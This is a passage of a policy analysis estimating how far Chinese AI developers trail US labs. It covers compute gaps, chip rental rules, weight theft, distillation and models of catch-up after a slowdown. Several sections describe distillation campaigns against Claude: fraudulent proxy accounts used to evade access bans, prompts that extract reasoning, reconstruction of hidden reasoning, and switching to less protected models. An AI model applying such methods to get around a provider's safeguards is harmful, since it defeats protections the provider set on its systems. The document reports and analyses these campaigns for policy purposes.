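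The table applies each estimate to a follower with one-sixteenth of the compute needed to reach the leader's present level. The follower benefits from better algorithms in every row, whether it invents them or learns them from others.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Compute needed after two years, as a share of today's | Wait if the follower's compute grows fivefold a year | Wait if the follower's compute stays the same |
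|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 11% | 12 months | 30 months |
| 6 times | 3% | 10 months | 19 months |
| 16 times | 0.4% | 8 months | 12 months |
| 60 times | 0.03% | 6 months | 8 months |

The wait ranges from six months to two and a half years, even though the follower starts with the same chips in every case. The estimates differ most when the supply of chips stops growing, since all the progress must then come from algorithms. Chip controls could therefore delay a follower by many months or by very few.

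The high figures may also include the effect of distillation, since later models can need less compute partly because they were trained on a stronger model's outputs. An analyst who used a 60-fold gain and then subtracted several more months for distillation would risk counting that effect twice.

### Innovating with fewer chips

The lag formula assumes that leader and follower have equally efficient algorithms. If the follower's algorithms were twice as efficient as the leader's, its 16-fold compute shortage would effectively be eightfold, and its lag would fall from 12 months to nine. If they were half as efficient, its lag would rise to 15 months.

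Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined whether developers with a tenth of the leader's compute could make up the difference this way. There is some reason to think they could. DeepSeek, for example, has introduced influential methods for saving memory and for training models by trial and error. Smaller developers can also take more risks with unusual designs, because a failed training run costs them less.

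But finding better algorithms also takes compute. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and a company with ten times as much can test more ideas. Some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. One is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Richer companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho notes that OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, and thinks companies with more compute are more likely to innovate faster.

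The lag formula works poorly just after a breakthrough, when a follower can gain a lot by copying one idea. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times higher. Under the formula, a tenfold shortage of compute should mean a lag of about ten months, but R1 appeared in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and came close to it on some benchmarks.

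Even perfect copying takes time, because the follower still needs to train a new model. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to advance. Followers also still need to run experiments. Epoch AI compared the research spending in MiniMax's and Z.ai's stock-market filings with the compute used for models released about a quarter later, and found that both companies spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. The leader can also copy its followers, especially those that publish their work.

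Ho concludes that invention, copying and distillation together probably don't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. He calls the evidence limited and doesn't rule out another breakthrough like reasoning models. His argument supports using compute to predict which developers will stay at the frontier, but it leaves considerable room for error in predicting how many months behind the others will be.

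### Where Chinese developers get their compute

Counting only the chips that China makes would greatly understate the computing power its developers can use. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Even Huawei depends on foreign parts, since only about 16% of its AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory.

China can obtain some American chips legally. In January 2026 the American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off in order to protect domestic chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations had calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies did buy more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work. These cards are usually used for games and design, and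 they fall just below the export limits.

Documented smuggling is smaller. One network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, some with their Nvidia labels replaced by those of an invented brand. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. Undetected smuggling could be much larger. After Malaysia began to require export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. That drop may indicate how much was being smuggled through South-East Asia, though some of the imports may have been legal.

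Renting provides more compute than either of these routes. Tencent rents advanced chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data on hard drives in suitcases because sending it over the internet could have taken months, and they planned to fly home with the finished model. Inspections of data centres in China would not have found the chips they used.

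Kimi K3, the best-known Chinese model of 2026, may have been trained under a similar arrangement. According to CFR, the White House said Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, Moonshot's access to foreign data centres was a better predictor of K3's arrival than Huawei's chip output.

Past export controls give mixed evidence on whether compute predicts catch-up. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* finds that limits on chipmaking tools significantly slowed China's chip industry, while limits on chips didn't stop Chinese laboratories from producing competitive models. The second finding is weaker evidence against the lag formula than it seems, because developers still had several ways to get chips under the controls. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap between the US and China hasn't changed much, which would explain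 why the capability gap hasn't either.

Compute is a weaker predictor for individual models. Epoch AI notes that the best model in each country isn't always the one trained with the most compute.

### The rental rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a rule into effect to try to close the rental route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. They also need one for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

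The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that also accounts for the precision of the arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The figures are consistent because the newer chips are more than twice as fast. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s each, a common arrangement, that single rental would have been about three times the limit.

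The limit of 750 chips is less than 1% of the Memphis cluster, so it seems low enough to prevent anyone from training a frontier model on rented chips without a licence. It is less restrictive for older capabilities. If each H100 can do 10^15 operations a second and developers achieve 40% of that, 750 of them could repeat R1's training in about five months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same number of chips will do in late 2027 what would take 2,250 today. BIS would therefore have to keep lowering the limit to prevent developers from reaching a given capability.

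The way BIS adds up compute may leave another gap. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. A company that rented 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites might therefore stay below the limit. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run separate experiments, which use most research compute.

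The rule should make future estimates easier, because data centres and chip exporters must now find out who ultimately owns their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Both measures would help analysts count rented compute, though neither amounts to inspection.

Early signs suggest that Chinese developers have lost some of their access to advanced chips. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it can't get enough of them, and Asian data centres now have spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites Reuters and Bloomberg. The spare capacity is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on a developer's explanation for its own delays. If American companies rent those chips instead, the compute ratio will rise further.

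A loss of chips affects future models, not those a developer has already trained, so an outsider would expect to see delayed releases first. The eventual change in the lag may be modest. At 15-fold growth, a developer that loses half its compute falls about three months further behind, and one that loses three-quarters falls about six. Tom's Hardware projects that the lag will grow from between three and six months to nine. That would require a developer to lose between half and three-quarters of its compute if compute were the only cause, and less if tighter protection against distillation also contributes.

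The rule can't be the only reason for Z.ai's delay. Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Operators that already serve Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so Chinese models released this winter may still rely on chips rented under the old rules.

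## Weights and distillation as predictors of catch-up

Chip counts don't measure what a follower can take from the leader. A follower that obtains the weights of the leader's best model reaches the leader's level as soon as it can run them. If it can only collect the model's answers and train on them, it improves more gradually, and only while it can get past the leader's defences.

### What stolen weights give a follower

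Suppose the leader's best model has an ECI of 160, the follower's has 153, and both developers gain 14 points a year. The follower is six months behind when it steals the weights of the leader's model. In the table, the follower's own research continues at the same pace.

| Months after the theft | Leader's best model | Follower's own best model | Best model the follower holds | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
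| Just before | 160 | 153 | 153 | 6 months |
| 0 | 160 | 153 | 160 | none |
| 3 | 163.5 | 156.5 | 160 | 3 months |
| 6 | 167 | 160 | 160 | 6 months |
| 12 | 174 | 167 | 167 | 6 months |

The lag disappears on the day the follower steals the leader's model, then grows by a month every month, because the leader keeps improving while the stolen model stays the same. After six months, the follower's own models have caught up with the stolen one, and the follower is no better off than if it had stolen nothing.

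A capable follower would gain somewhat more from the theft. It could train the stolen model further, use it for research and generate as many outputs as its chips allow, including the reasoning that the leader hides from customers. If further training added 3.5 points, the head start would last nine months instead of six. But the weights don't come with the data and code used to produce them, or with the chips to train a successor. A follower that also stole the training code would benefit for longer, because it could use the leader's methods on its next model.

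The regrowth hardly matters for a fixed threshold. If the leader's model can help someone make a biological weapon, stealing its weights cuts the follower's time to that level from months to almost nothing. Nuclear breakout estimates have a similar weakness, since they don't account for a state that buys weapons-grade uranium instead of enriching it. But inspectors can find a shortfall where uranium has been stolen, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place, so the leader may never notice.

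Trend lines can't predict a theft, so an analyst can only estimate how long the follower would need without one and the chance that a theft happens first. If the follower would need nine months and the chance of theft is 10% a year, there is about an 8% chance that a theft lets it catch up sooner. The 10% is illustrative, and nobody has a good way to measure the real figure.

### Security and known thefts

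In 2024 RAND sorted defences for model weights into five levels, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its defences when it launched Claude Opus 4, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated states.

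Because weights are large, limiting transfer speed gives their owner much more time to notice that they are being copied. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware. Copying them would take three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but two weeks at ten megabits per second.

None of the best-known security failures gave outsiders the weights of a leading closed model. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Earlier that year a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read about the company's designs, but did not reach the systems that hold its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about Google's AI chips and data centres while he had ties to Chinese companies.

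These cases are weak evidence of how often theft happens, since a successful thief has reason to keep quiet. Outsiders might suspect a theft if a follower's scores suddenly jumped without a matching increase in compute, but a new training method or heavy distillation could produce the same jump.

### Open release

When Moonshot published K3's weights, even a company with no AI laboratory could move to about five months behind the frontier. Because such a company does no research of its own, its lag then grows by a month every month until somebody publishes a better model.

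A follower also needs the hardware to run the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving K3 and describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. The best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 below. Published lags for open models therefore apply to well-equipped followers, and a small group with less hardware is further behind.

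Mozilla counts 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the full recipe for the training data. Recipients can't learn how to make the next model from the weights alone, but they can build on them. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, trained its own coding model on top of a Chinese one, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

Developers also change their minds about publishing weights. Epoch AI notes that Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, and that by April 2026 Meta seemed to be backing away from them. Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek published R1. Estimating when a capability will become freely available therefore depends partly on predicting company policy.

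### Why a strong model's answers are cheap training data

Language models first learn by imitating text, and developers have nearly exhausted the text on the internet. American companies now use more than half their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. In reinforcement learning, a developer sets the model a goal, such as solving a maths problem, and lets it experiment until it succeeds.

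Training a model by trial and error is expensive because most attempts at a hard problem fail. Early in training, a model might solve the problem once in 100 tries. The developer pays for all 100, and in the simplest form of the method learns only whether each final answer was right. By the end of training, the model may succeed nearly every time, so a customer can buy a complete worked solution for the price of a single attempt.

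The follower trains its own model to predict that solution token by token. A solution of 5,000 tokens gives the model 5,000 small corrections, whereas a failed attempt in reinforcement learning may give it only a single signal that it failed. The follower also does not have to pay for the failed attempts. CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, points out that the follower can concentrate on particular skills by choosing which questions to ask.

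DeepSeek demonstrated the effect by training a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own most powerful model. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times. But matching a frontier model across many skills would take far more data.

A model's size also limits what it can learn from another model's outputs. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs, using two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and a test of advanced science, GPQA. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each token.

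| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model seems to have kept most of R1's ability on MATH, but it has kept very little on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. A follower that reported only its MATH score would look much closer to the frontier than it was.

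Distillation doesn't remove the need for computing power either. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the copy's capability depends partly on how many outputs the follower can get and partly on how much compute it has for training. A follower will probably still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

The leader's model can also help a trailing developer with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers, so that Claude's judgements could serve as the reward when DeepSeek trained its own model. Other distillers used Claude to write tens of thousands of tasks for their models to practise on.

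### The scale of the campaigns

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says Chinese developers get around this by using proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from ordinary customers.

In its February report, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with three Chinese companies. Its September report gave much higher figures, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

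| Company | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | named, no count given here |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million, June to July |

Hindustan Times puts the September total at more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. According to Infobae, Alibaba's accounts added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba trained three versions of its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot allegedly passed its customers' questions to Claude without telling them and showed them Claude's answers.

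These counts include only what Anthropic detected and attributed. In June it had told American senators about 28.8 million exchanges with Alibaba between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Traffic later peaked at just under three million exchanges a day, so July can account for at most 93 million of the 151 million, which leaves at least 58 million outside July. Unless the June count stopped early in the month, Anthropic had missed many exchanges.

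Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells the model that the distillers copied, wants Congress to outlaw the practice, and argues that distillation makes export controls look less effective than they are. American agencies support the general accusation. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. But the American government is also a party to the dispute, and neither it nor Anthropic has shown how much the data improved any particular model.

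The three companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. China's commerce ministry said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Others in China defend the practice instead of denying it. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical magazine, described it in August as a legitimate way to keep AI development open, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI.

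The number of exchanges seems a poor predictor of how fast a company catches up. Anthropic attributed more than 40 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Z.ai, yet Z.ai and Moonshot were the Chinese companies that scaling01 found improving fastest. The periods differ and some traffic surely escaped detection, but data quality also matters. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert explains that distillers often spend many tokens cleaning up existing data to get a few good ones. He considers the likely impact of the February campaigns "very mixed".

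Past a certain point, more data may add little. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude, 25 times as many. If so, MiniMax's progress depended more on how it used the data than on how much it had.

### How many months distillation is worth

The most widely cited estimate comes from IFP, and ChinaTalk describes its method. IFP starts from the lag of about 13 months that America's compute advantage should produce. It then uses the few available experiments, such as DeepSeek's with R1, to estimate that distillation removes about half of that lag, or 6.5 months.

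A 16-fold compute gap consists of two fourfold gaps, and under the lag formula each accounts for the same number of months. Halving the lag is therefore equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* accordingly compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

Everything therefore depends on whether fourfold is right. The table keeps IFP's 16-fold ratio and 13-month lag and changes only the saving.

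| Compute saved by distillation | Months recovered | Lag that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 | 9.8 months |
| 3 times | 5.2 | 7.8 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 6.5 months |
| 6 times | 8.4 | 4.6 months |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 2.2 months |

The experiments don't settle which row applies. Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with others and found that distillation cut the training compute needed for a given GPQA score by a factor of several, and for a given MATH score by a factor of hundreds or more. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a broader test. It beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper bound on what distillation saved in that case. Anson Ho says he "weakly" guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of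 several.

IFP's estimate leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's average of seven. This match supports the estimate less than it seems to, because the measured lag also reflects everything else that helps or hinders Chinese developers, and the Federal Reserve's lower compute ratio would explain the measured lag without any distillation.

The estimate also depends on the choice of test. On private tests, where Tveit Ihle found Chinese models eight to ten months behind, the same subtraction gives an estimate of only three to five months recovered through distillation. Distillation may raise scores on familiar tests more than it raises general ability. Ho suspects this, and notes that the small models OpenAI makes from its larger ones often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

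Saif Khan estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. His estimate implies that distillation shortens the gap by somewhat less than IFP's figure. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict access to models. The evidence suggests that distillation probably shortens the gap by several months, but it is not precise enough to support a forecast that depends on the difference between 6 and 6.5 months.

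### Ideas, training environments and people

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind. The term covers every way in which a follower saves effort by being behind. ChinaTalk thinks that together these shorten the lag by a little more than IFP's 6.5 months, and estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without them.

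One of those ways is to buy training material late. Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of tasks with a means of checking the result. Leading companies pay a premium for new environments, and the sellers often offer them to more buyers at a far lower price some months later. If the price falls to a tenth, a follower that waits can get the same training and spend the savings on chips.

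The same applies to human expertise. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) describes how Western laboratories pay specialists in fields such as medicine and finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese laboratories then get much of that expertise by distilling Western models. The essay argues that they don't have to, because China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. If it is right, cutting off distillation would raise Chinese developers' costs and delay them for a while, but they could eventually replace the lost expertise.

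Followers also get ideas from published research and gossip, and sometimes they only need to know that something works. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. Counting messages or accounts doesn't measure this kind of help, and a leader can't withdraw it after launching the product.

Researchers who change jobs take methods with them, but this seems to help China less than the other channels. Epoch AI notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that people move between richer and poorer laboratories in both directions. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, chose to build his team from people trained in China. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence that hiring researchers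 from abroad is important, though it shows that China can develop strong researchers at home.

### The autumn 2026 countermeasures

In August, researchers found a way to extract the model reasoning that Anthropic and OpenAI hide from customers, and both companies acted to block it. On 12 October, Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers recovered hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts before the company's changes and in less than 1% afterward.

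Anthropic now restricts how reasoning data can move between accounts, so that a distiller can't collect it through one account and unlock it through another. A classifier, a program that sorts requests, blocks extraction attempts in two stages, and Anthropic puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%. The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, and it charges for the queries it blocks. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists these measures. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic may lose 5 to 7% of its revenue as a result, which suggests that the company is serious about the policy.

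The 90 to 99% cut is Anthropic's own estimate, and it can't include extraction that Anthropic fails to notice. Even if the estimate is accurate, a lot of data could still get out. A 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, though a frontier model would need more examples than the small model in that experiment.

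Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards. ChinaTalk gives several reasons to agree.

- Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data.
- Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved dramatically when trained on the reconstructions.
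- In programming, much of the useful information is in plain sight. The customer has to see which files the model edits and which commands it runs, and can test whether the code works.

The last point matters most for forecasts, because Chinese developers have copied coding ability more than any other and are closest to the frontier in it. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges focused on coding, and Alibaba's campaign also targeted software engineering and long tasks. If hidden reasoning matters less in coding, Chinese models could stay close to the frontier there while falling behind in mathematics or science.

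Strong protections on the newest model can push distillers towards older ones. According to Infobae, Z.ai first tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable, found its protections too hard to beat and turned to Claude Opus 4.6, which dates from February. Learning from an older model should lengthen the follower's lag. However, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos in Anthropic's own attack tests, so either Z.ai learned enough from the older model or it added a good deal itself.

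Nobody has yet measured how the countermeasures have affected the lag, and it's too early to expect much effect. Developers can keep using the data they collected before October, and a training run may take three months. The lag can grow by at most one month per month, even if the follower stops improving altogether. If IFP's estimate is right and distillation had ended completely on 12 October, the lag could not grow from 6.5 months to 13 before late April 2027. If Chinese developers kept improving at half the leader's pace, that increase would take until November 2027.

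The loss of distillation will be hard to separate from other causes of delay. The American rule on rented chips took effect five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and either could delay the next Chinese models. ByteDance is a useful comparison because it claims not to distil other companies' models. If its rivals slow down this winter and ByteDance does not, the loss of distillation is a more likely cause than the loss of chips, provided that ByteDance has lost a similar share of its chips.

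### Whether copying can overtake

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil models from outside. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese technology outlet LatePost, translated by AI Under Heaven, he argued that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so it could at best keep closing the gap, and "it will be difficult to truly surpass". Another report attributed the decision to a wish to avoid trouble with the White House. ByteDance had already banned distillation of closed models in 2023, so the change was smaller than it sounds.

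A simple model shows why copying alone stops short. Suppose the leader gains *a* points a year and the follower gains *b* from its own research. Copying also closes a fraction *k* of the capability gap *G* each year, since there is more to learn from a model that is further ahead. The gap then changes by:

Change in the gap per year = a − b − kG

The gap settles where its rate of change is zero, at G = (*a* − *b*) / *k*. If the leader gains 14 points a year (*a*), the follower's own research yields 7 (*b*) and the rate of copying (*k*) is 1, the gap settles at 7 points, or six months of the leader's progress. Doubling the rate of copying halves the gap to 3.5 points, but no rate of copying closes it completely. With or without copying, the follower overtakes the leader only if *b* exceeds *a*.

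Copying could still help a trailing developer take the lead. Epoch AI points out that a follower near the frontier needs a smaller breakthrough to leap ahead than one far behind. A distilled model can also improve through reinforcement learning, so it may surpass the model it was distilled from. But Zhang warns that a company that spends its effort collecting another company's outputs may never build the tools and skills to do without them. Liang Wenfeng expressed a similar worry in 2024, when he said that China would "forever be a follower" if it did not move from imitation to originality.

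Self-improving AI could make this matter more. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told Hindustan Times that AI systems which build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that laboratories relying on distillation won't have. AI Under Heaven considers the opposite possibility, that a Chinese laboratory distils a model capable of improving itself and never needs to copy again. Even then, the laboratory would need enough chips to keep up with the leader's research.

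Zhang has acknowledged that giving up distillation is causing ByteDance to fall behind. That is some evidence that distillation saves months, since ByteDance is falling behind despite having money, users and access to a large cluster of Nvidia's best chips. It can tolerate weaker models for a while because it earns its money elsewhere, which some of its Chinese rivals can't do.

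## How long a leader can slow down before it is caught

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called on American AI companies to slow down so that safety work can keep up. He thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But in a passage quoted by Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI, he writes that slowing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian regimes, and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if America slows by more than that. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, reasons similarly. According to 80,000 Hours, he said that America is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

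Figures like six to nine months are usually calendar lags, but the limit on a slowdown depends on catch-up time. This is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped today. The two are equal only if the follower keeps its present pace after the leader stops. Chinese developers would probably slow down, because their pace depends partly on American models and methods, and they would have nothing new to copy from a leader that had stopped.

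### Catch-up time after a halt

Gan splits the follower's progress into two parts. Its own research adds *b* points a month. Diffusion, which covers everything a follower gains from the leader's advances, closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining capability gap *G* each month:

Follower's pace = b + δG

This is the earlier model of copying, counted by the month. Diffusion fades as the gap closes.

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's whole pace. Closing a small slice of the gap, dG, therefore takes dG / (b + δG) months. Adding up the slices from the starting gap down to zero gives the catch-up time, T*:

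T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / b

Here G is the gap at the moment of the halt, ln is the natural logarithm, and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at that moment. The follower gets half its pace from the leader if *u* is 1, and about four-fifths if *u* is 3.9.

A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at b + δG, and so was the leader. The calendar lag was therefore G / (b + δG). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives:

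T* / lag = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

As u approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, so Amodei's limit is exactly right for a follower that takes nothing from the leader. For any other follower that has been keeping pace, the catch-up time is longer than the lag.

Suppose both developers gain 14 ECI points a year and the follower is 7 points, or six months, behind. If u is 1, the ratio is 2 × 0.693 / 1, or 1.39, and the follower needs 8.3 months to catch up. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.589 / 3.9, or 2.0, and it needs 12 months. The table shows the remaining gap in points after the leader halts.

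| Months after the halt | Follower took nothing from the leader | Half its pace came from the leader | Four-fifths came from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 6 | level | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 9 | ahead | ahead | 0.9 |
| 12 | ahead | ahead | level |

Most of the extra time comes at the end, when the leader has very little lead left. A leader that wants to keep half its lead must restart after 3.0 months in the first case, 3.5 in the second and 3.8 in the third. Amodei's simple rule is nearly right for a short halt that preserves much of the lead, even if diffusion is strong. It is badly wrong only for a leader willing to let the follower come close.

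It would also be hard to tell early on which case applied, because after three months the three gaps differ by about half a point, well within the index's error.

### Where the 12 months comes from

Gan assumed, rather than found, that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. The AI Futures Project had proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months, as judgements in a worked example, and Gan calculated how much diffusion would make both figures true. In his full model, where research speeds up during the chase, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share that nobody has measured.

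The estimate that 81% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion is sensitive to the assumed lag. With a catch-up time of 12 months and constant research speeds, a four-month lag implies 94% and an eight-month lag implies 58%. The 81% can't be used as evidence for the 12-month catch-up time, because it was calculated from that time.

The follower in Gan's model does its own research at 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability and date. We can roughly check this figure against estimates of compute. In the model, four times the compute only doubles the pace, so the follower would have 1.7% of the leader's research compute, and the leader would need 58 times as much as the follower. Most published estimates of America's compute advantage are lower than that.

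Gan also recalculates the catch-up time for followers that do more of their own research, keeping the six-month lag and the follower's initial speed unchanged. The first column below shows his research speeds as compute ratios, converted by the same square-root rule.

| Leader's research compute, relative to the follower's | Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
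|---|---|---|
| 58 times | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 14 times | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 6 times | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 2 times | none | 6.0 months |

The catch-up time would be a little above nine months with the Institute for Progress's 16-fold ratio, and about seven and a half months with the Federal Reserve's ratio of about five. These figures assume that the follower uses its chips as well as the leader does. If the leader has better algorithms, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks likely, the follower's research is slower and the catch-up time is longer. Even so, the compute estimates suggest that 12 months is towards the high end for a six-month lag.

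The Institute for Progress's estimate that distillation recovers half of America's lead compares two lags, about 13 months without distillation and 6.5 with it. It does not settle the value of u, because Gan's share describes the follower's pace at one moment and how much of that pace would fade if the leader stopped. Nothing in the estimate supports reading "half the lead" as "half the pace", which would set u at 1 and give a catch-up time of about nine months for a 6.5-month lag.

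The Institute's calculation treats distillation as equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. If that benefit lasted until the follower caught up, a leader that halted would be caught in 6.5 months. If the benefit disappeared on the day of the halt, and the follower's effective compute kept growing at the same rate, it would take 13 months. The real figure should fall in between, because the follower could still distill the leader's last models but would gain less and less from doing so.

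### Slowing without stopping

In a second essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. A leader that slows down may have much more time before it is caught than one that stops.

If the leader keeps gaining *a* points a month, the gap moves towards (a − b) / δ, as in the earlier model. The follower therefore never overtakes the leader if the leader's reduced pace is at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader is slower than that, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches its final goal first.

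The next table shows how long the follower takes to draw level once the leader slows. As before, the follower starts six months behind a leader that gains 14 points a year until it slows.

| Leader's new pace, points a year | Follower took nothing from the leader | Half its pace came from the leader | Four-fifths came from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 months | never | never |
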